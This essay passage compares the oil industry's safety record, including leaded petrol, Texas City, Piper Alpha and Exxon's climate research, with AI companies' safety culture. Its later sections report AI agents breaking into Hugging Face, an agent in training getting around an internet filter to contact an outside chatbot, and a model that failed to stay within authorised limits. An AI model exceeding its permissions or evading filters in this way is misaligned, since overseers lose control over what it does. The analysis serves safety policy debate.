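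The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 people in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and compared those exposed to leaded petrol with those who were not. It found no clear cases of lead poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, provided that companies followed proper rules for making and handling the additive. It also warned that longer use by many more people might cause less obvious disease, and asked the government to keep studying the question.

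The government didn't pay for that research, and for decades industry-funded scientists did most of it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends preparing tools and ideas before a crisis, so they are ready when people want them. In 1925 officials had the public's attention but no long-term data on low doses of lead, and seven months was too short to collect any.

The companies responded to the deaths by improving ventilation, enclosing more of the process and limiting how much lead went into each gallon. These changes helped the workers, whose injuries had been sudden and public, far more than they helped children living beside busy roads. Those children would absorb small amounts of lead for years, and no one could say which car had harmed them.

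Duvenaud told Gates that he feared a similar dependence on AI, in which systems become too important to the economy for anyone to switch off. Leaded petrol was much simpler than AI, and engineers knew of a substitute from the start, but drivers in some countries still bought it in the twenty-first century.

### Did the early industry neglect safety?

The analogy's second premise is wrong if it means that the early oil industry ignored the dangers it could see. Within about 30 years of Drake's well, lamp oil was subject to legal limits, chemical tests and inspections, insurers restricted its storage, and the world's largest refiner was promoting its reliable quality, though some of the limits were weak and some sellers evaded them.

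Early refiners focused mainly on dangers that could injure a customer or destroy valuable property, because customers, insurers and property owners could make them respond, while people downstream of a refinery usually couldn't. Conscience may have motivated some refiners, but it is hard to find a major change before 1930 that it mainly caused.

A defender of the analogy could reply that refiners never had a real safety culture. They only gave way to pressure, one danger at a time, and if they had acted from conviction, their concern might have extended to rivers and exhaust fumes too. That is possible, but the argument then depends on an industry that never existed. A historian could find better evidence by comparing refineries under the same laws and checking whether those with the best records on lamp oil and fires also put less waste into the water.

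Standard Oil sold more dependable kerosene than many of its rivals and wasted less of its crude oil. Both practices were profitable, so they don't show that one careful habit led to another. The company's successor in New Jersey was just as capable of careful chemistry in 1924, when it helped to put lead into petrol.

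## What oil's safety record implies for AI

In the 1870s, a refiner could sell safer lamp oil and still pollute a river. Modern oil companies are a better test of the analogy because they employed safety engineers and kept records that investigators could read after a disaster. If the analogy is right, habits that prevented everyday accidents should also have helped prevent disasters, and companies that were good at preventing disasters should have dealt better with the damage their products did to the climate.

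### A refinery with its best injury rate ever

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a tall tower that separates lighter liquids from heavier ones. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid in without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while the tower filled, and the backup alarm failed to sound. Liquid shot out of a vent stack, evaporated and exploded, probably when a nearby truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 people in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the equipment, and injured another 180.

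The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the American agency that investigates such accidents, found that BP managers were wrong to judge safety mainly by the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers each year. In July 2004 refinery staff told a senior executive that this rate was the refinery's "best ever". But leaks and other accidental releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

The injury rate mostly reflects personal safety, the prevention of falls and other accidents that usually hurt one person at a time. Preventing explosions and large releases is called process safety, and it takes different work, since a handrail that prevents falls won't keep a corroded pipe from leaking. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP's improving injury figures had given it "a false sense of confidence".

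Suppose a refinery halves its injuries from falls, while poor maintenance raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. If an explosion would kill 15 people, expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.075 to 0.3 a year. But in 49 years out of 50 there is no explosion, and the refinery reports half as many injuries from falls.

People at Texas City saw the danger before the explosion. Workers told consultants that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about a catastrophe. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Senior executives had considered stepping in but didn't because injury rates had improved. They had asked for a 25 percent budget cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager got less than half of it reversed. In 2003 BP had stopped counting completed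 process-safety tasks towards bonuses. The share of these tasks that staff completed fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004.

Texas City is good evidence that a company can get better at preventing small accidents while the risk of a large one grows. It is weaker evidence that the improvement causes the growing risk, because BP was also cutting maintenance. Good habits didn't spread easily between BP's refineries. The Baker panel found an open, trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point in Washington state, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. BP had owned most of its American refineries for only a few years, so the habits may have needed more time to spread.

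An AI company could make BP's mistake if it judged safety by how rarely its chatbot insulted users, while its agents exceeded their permissions more and more often. Present alignment work is most likely to help with larger risks if it deals with failures like agents exceeding their permissions.

The engineer who reviewed AI research for MIRI also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not notice a flat spare until she needs it. The silent alarm at Texas City was a hidden failure. The engineer fears that training a model to pass tests for deception could turn evident failures into hidden ones.

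The industry learned some specific lessons from the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes new standards that keep lightweight trailers out of dangerous areas, limit working hours and define indicators of process safety. Some operators at Texas City had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. In 2013, a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, began to require blast-resistant trailers for contractors during major maintenance, and nobody died when the refinery exploded in 2018.

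The CSB has now closed 25 of its 26 recommendations. The one still open is that the government should make companies review the effect on safety before they cut budgets, reorganise or reduce staff. Moving trailers was easier than changing how executives made decisions. In 2022 two workers died in a fire at the Toledo refinery after liquid had again overfilled a vessel.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

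Britain had already changed its approach to such dangers after a worse disaster. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal disc. The night crew didn't know this and started the pump when another failed. Gas leaked past the disc and exploded, and 167 people died. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into pipelines connected to the burning one, partly because their managers were reluctant to stop production on their own authority.

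Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that the crew had long been careless with the paperwork meant to show each shift which equipment was out of use. A government inspector who visited the month before had not discovered this.

Until then, operators mainly had to obey detailed rules. Regulations made in 1992 also required each operator to write a safety case for its own installation, a document that identifies what could cause a major accident, explains how the operator will prevent it, and shows how people could escape. The operator has to reduce each risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth, and can't run the installation until the regulator accepts the case. The government also moved responsibility for safety from its energy department, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

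The operator now had to show that its platform was safe, instead of leaving inspectors to find the dangers. Britain hasn't had another platform disaster on that scale, but such disasters are so rare that this may be partly luck.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe.

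A safety case for AI would require a developer to state how much risk remained after all its safeguards. MIRI's engineer knew of no major AI company that had published such a figure by the end of 2025. In the engineer's experience, the highest risk that oil companies routinely accept from a single source is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. The engineer thinks a mature industry would stop work at once if it faced anything like the risk of extinction that AI researchers estimate. This may overestimate the caution of mature industries, since the Texas City refinery kept running after people there predicted a death.

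### Deepwater Horizon

Five years after Texas City, BP had another disaster, this time while drilling for oil in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. That day the crew and BP's supervisors misread a pressure test that showed the well wasn't sealed. Gas rushed up and exploded, killing 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

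A presidential commission blamed poor management at BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well. It also blamed the regulator, which had to both police drilling and collect money from it. The commission recommended borrowing from the British safety-case approach. BP had already begun to reform its refineries, but that did not prevent similar mistakes in its drilling business.

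ExxonMobil's record gives the analogy more support. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon set up a strict company-wide system for managing risk. In 2006 ExxonMobil abandoned Blackbeard, a very deep well in the Gulf, because of the danger of a blowout, even though it had spent well over $100 million on the well. A company can therefore learn from one kind of disaster to avoid another. But Exxon learned this only after an enormous oil spill, whereas under the analogy work on small dangers should be enough.

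### What oil companies knew about the climate

The oil industry knew by 1965 that its products might change the climate. That November, Frank Ikard, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, told its annual meeting about a new report by the US president's science advisers. He said that, according to the report, carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas might alter the Earth's heat balance enough by 2000 to cause marked changes in climate.

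Exxon later hired scientists to study global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the scientists' forecasts from 1977 to 2003 with what happened. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test. On average, they predicted warming of 0.2°C per decade, close to the actual rate.

The company's leaders gave the public a different impression. Exxon belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group that stressed the uncertainties and opposed mandatory emissions cuts. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. ExxonMobil denies hiding what it knew, and its scientists did publish much of their work in journals, but Raymond's claim contradicted their findings.

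*Safety, security, and the unintended implications of cutting the academic ties* (Oviedo-Trespalacios, Bouchaut and colleagues, 2025) credits joint research by universities and the fossil fuel industry with many well-known ideas about process safety, and says that other industries have benefited from them. Drug manufacturers, for instance, now use a method in which a team goes through a plant step by step and asks what would happen if a flow or temperature were wrong. The same article describes executives who funded climate denial campaigns after their own scientists had measured the risk. So the industry had the technical skill and foresight that are needed according to the analogy.

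The records of BP and ExxonMobil also fit the analogy poorly. In 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, broke with most of the industry and said that companies should act on climate change. BP set a target for emissions from its own operations and met it early. ExxonMobil was much slower to accept the problem, but it had the stricter system for preventing accidents, while BP went on to have the Texas City and Deepwater Horizon disasters. The analogy predicts that the company better at one problem would also be better at the other, because one safety culture would cover both. The opposite happened here, though two companies are too few to prove much.

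The likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own property, while climate change is an externality of selling oil that works as the buyer wants. Even perfect process safety can't prevent that harm. Suppose a company used to spill one barrel in every 10,000 and now spills none. It sells the extra barrel, a customer burns it, and slightly more carbon dioxide enters the air. For most of the twentieth century, an oil company could prevent the harm only by selling less oil. In 2020 BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent by 2030, but it weakened the promise in 2023 and dropped it in 2025.

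### Could an earlier safety culture have changed this?

A better version of the analogy would rely less on the companies' conscience. Suppose that after the leaded petrol deaths of 1924, Congress had made fuel companies pay for independent research on everyone who breathed the exhaust, and had let the Surgeon General ban a fuel if the research showed harm. By 1965 officials would have had 40 years of practice in dealing with harm that builds up slowly. Ikard's warning would have reached a regulator with data, staff and the power to act, and even a selfish company might have started looking for other products.

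Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* gives an example of early preparation that proved useful. Congress had recently passed a very large package of clean energy spending, and much of its careful detail came from organisations that had spent years working out policies and earning politicians' trust. Congress repealed a large part of the package in 2025, so such gains can be lost.

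We can't know how the oil industry would have developed under stronger early regulators, because there was only one oil industry. A United States willing to pass a law strengthening regulators in 1925 would also have differed in other ways, so even if its oil industry had turned out cleaner, we couldn't say whether safety culture was the cause. Other industries give some idea of what is possible.

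Aviation has the safety culture that proponents of the analogy hope for. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and flying has become very safe. But airlines' carbon emissions kept growing until the pandemic, and their main international agreement on emissions relies heavily on paying for reductions elsewhere. Airlines have a stronger incentive to prevent crashes, which kill customers and frighten the rest, than to cut emissions, which cost them very little.

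Nuclear power supports the analogy better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, because they realised that one careless company could ruin them all. Congress also made them pay a fee on nuclear electricity for the disposal of their waste, which they paid for about 30 years. A law can therefore make an industry pay for harm in the distant future, although the United States still has no permanent place to put the waste.

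The chemical company DuPont's part in damaging the ozone layer provides the closest test of the analogy. DuPont began in 1802 as a gunpowder maker, and its founder introduced safety rules within a few years, an approach the analogy supports. Two centuries later, its safety programme was still among the most admired in industry. But DuPont also became a major producer of the lead additive for petrol and of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

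When chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, DuPont questioned the science and resisted regulation for more than a decade. It supported international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. By then CFCs were a small part of its sales, it expected to profit from substitutes, and governments had agreed on a treaty. The ozone layer is now recovering. In this case, at least, it took evidence, rules and a substitute to make a company give up a harmful product, even though it had built a safety culture early and kept it for generations.

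### When safety helps an industry grow

Safety can also increase the later harm, because more people will buy kerosene if they trust it not to explode. Suppose better refining halves the number of accidents per barrel but triples sales. Total accidents will rise by 50 percent, and refinery pollution will triple because the amount per barrel hasn't changed.

Safety probably wasn't the main reason the kerosene market grew. The price fell from about 26 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 8 cents in 1885, and people had bought kerosene in large quantities even when it was dangerous. If refiners had left the naphtha in, kerosene might have caused thousands more burns, and the oil industry might still have grown to about the same size.

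Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, whose subtitle is *A Climb to Armageddon?*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher, so she will fall further, and it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will at some point fail badly, which they define as directly killing at least 10,000 people.
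2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails like this, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If the premises are true, we shouldn't make AI safer. The argument is presented as a puzzle, and people who work on AI safety are challenged to say which premise is wrong.

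A small model with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and the damage grows by a fraction g each year as AI becomes more powerful. In every year until the first failure, the chance of one is q. The expected damage from the first failure is then

q ÷ [1 − (1 − q)(1 + g)]

as long as the part in square brackets is above zero. If g is 10 percent and q is 20 percent, the answer is about 1.7 units. If safety work halves q to 10 percent, the answer rises to 10 units, because the first failure now comes after ten years on average instead of five.

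This depends on the yearly risk staying at 10 percent forever. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every year, AI has about an 81 percent chance of never failing in this way, and the expected damage is only about 0.2 units. So the crucial question is whether safety can keep improving faster than the danger grows.

Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that AI can be made almost perfectly safe. Safety always depends on fallible people, such as the programmers who write the code and the officials who set the rules. Near-perfect safety also requires very precise control, while a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Even if AI helps to make itself safer, a brief period when the dangers outpace the safeguards could be enough for a catastrophe. These are good reasons not to expect perfect safety, but they don't show that a serious failure is certain.

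Another reply is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to every climb, so helping with the next one would be wrong too. This assumes that a climber who falls without chalk climbs less afterwards, but she may get up and start again. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Cappelen and colleagues would count this as a low fall because nobody died, and OpenAI released a more capable model less than two months later. If companies keep building after small failures, withholding safety measures won't keep AI weak.

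The argument works best against measures that mainly make AI easier to sell. Cappelen and colleagues point out that an AI system that seems safe attracts money, which speeds up the development of a more dangerous one. Training a chatbot to be pleasant and reliable may have this effect. They accept that other measures are more like handles fixed to a cliff, which make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she slips. Cutting agents off from the internet, for example, makes an attack less likely and limits the damage when an agent misbehaves.

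### What AI companies did in 2026

Extinction from misaligned AI would be more like an explosion than like climate change, because no developer wants it and it would kill the developer too. The oil industry's failure on climate is therefore less relevant to this risk than to harms of normal use, such as job loss. Still, an AI company's owners are a tiny fraction of the eight billion people it might endanger. They would receive most of the gains, so they may accept a risk that everyone else would refuse.

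Second Thoughts finds some hope in many AI builders' admission that AI is dangerous, which few people in the fossil fuel industry admitted about their own product for much of its history. But admitting a danger is only a start. The head of the oil industry's own association described the danger of fossil fuels in 1965.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. BP could have made the same argument about cutting its oil output. Both companies wrote their own promises and could cancel them when keeping them became expensive.

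Two AI companies paused or delayed some of their work after the July break-in. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. These decisions show that a 2026 essay in the energy-policy magazine *Resources* overstated its case when it argued that no AI company has an incentive to slow down without federal rules.

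These pauses look mostly like reactions to an attack on a real company and widespread alarm, and they were short. BP also acted quickly after accidents. Before 2005, managers at its Texas City refinery had launched one safety initiative after another, but consultants found that the initiatives did not outlast the tenures of the managers who started them.

OpenAI's actions in September are better evidence of a habit. On 20 September an agent in training got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and any use of them that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for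 October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

Texas City's managers failed to act on this kind of warning. The same vent stack had eight serious releases before the explosion, and neither BP nor the previous owner investigated them properly. OpenAI, by contrast, held back a product because of a bad test result, before any customer had used it. It was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at the time, so the delay may have been costly. But it was also facing a Senate investigation and intense public attention, so we can't tell from those few weeks what it will do when that pressure is gone.

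Some of the people most worried about safety are leaving AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and gave up shares that had not yet vested. Former employees of AI companies spoke at a New York City Council hearing in October. Their freedom to speak is valuable, since staff at the Texas City refinery hid some incidents because they feared the consequences. But each resignation leaves a company with one fewer employee who is likely to object.

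Outside checks could make these reactions routine. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a safety committee on each board. But the accord has no legal force. After Piper Alpha, a British regulator could refuse to let an oil platform operate, while the accord gives auditors no such power over AI models.

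It would help if AI companies published the equivalent of Texas City's leak count, such as how many times per million tasks agents exceeded their permissions and how many safety repairs were overdue. They could also tie managers' bonuses to these numbers, as BP did with process-safety tasks until 2003. If a company delayed a profitable model because the numbers were bad, while a rival was ahead and no journalist was asking, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting safety culture than the pauses of August 2026.
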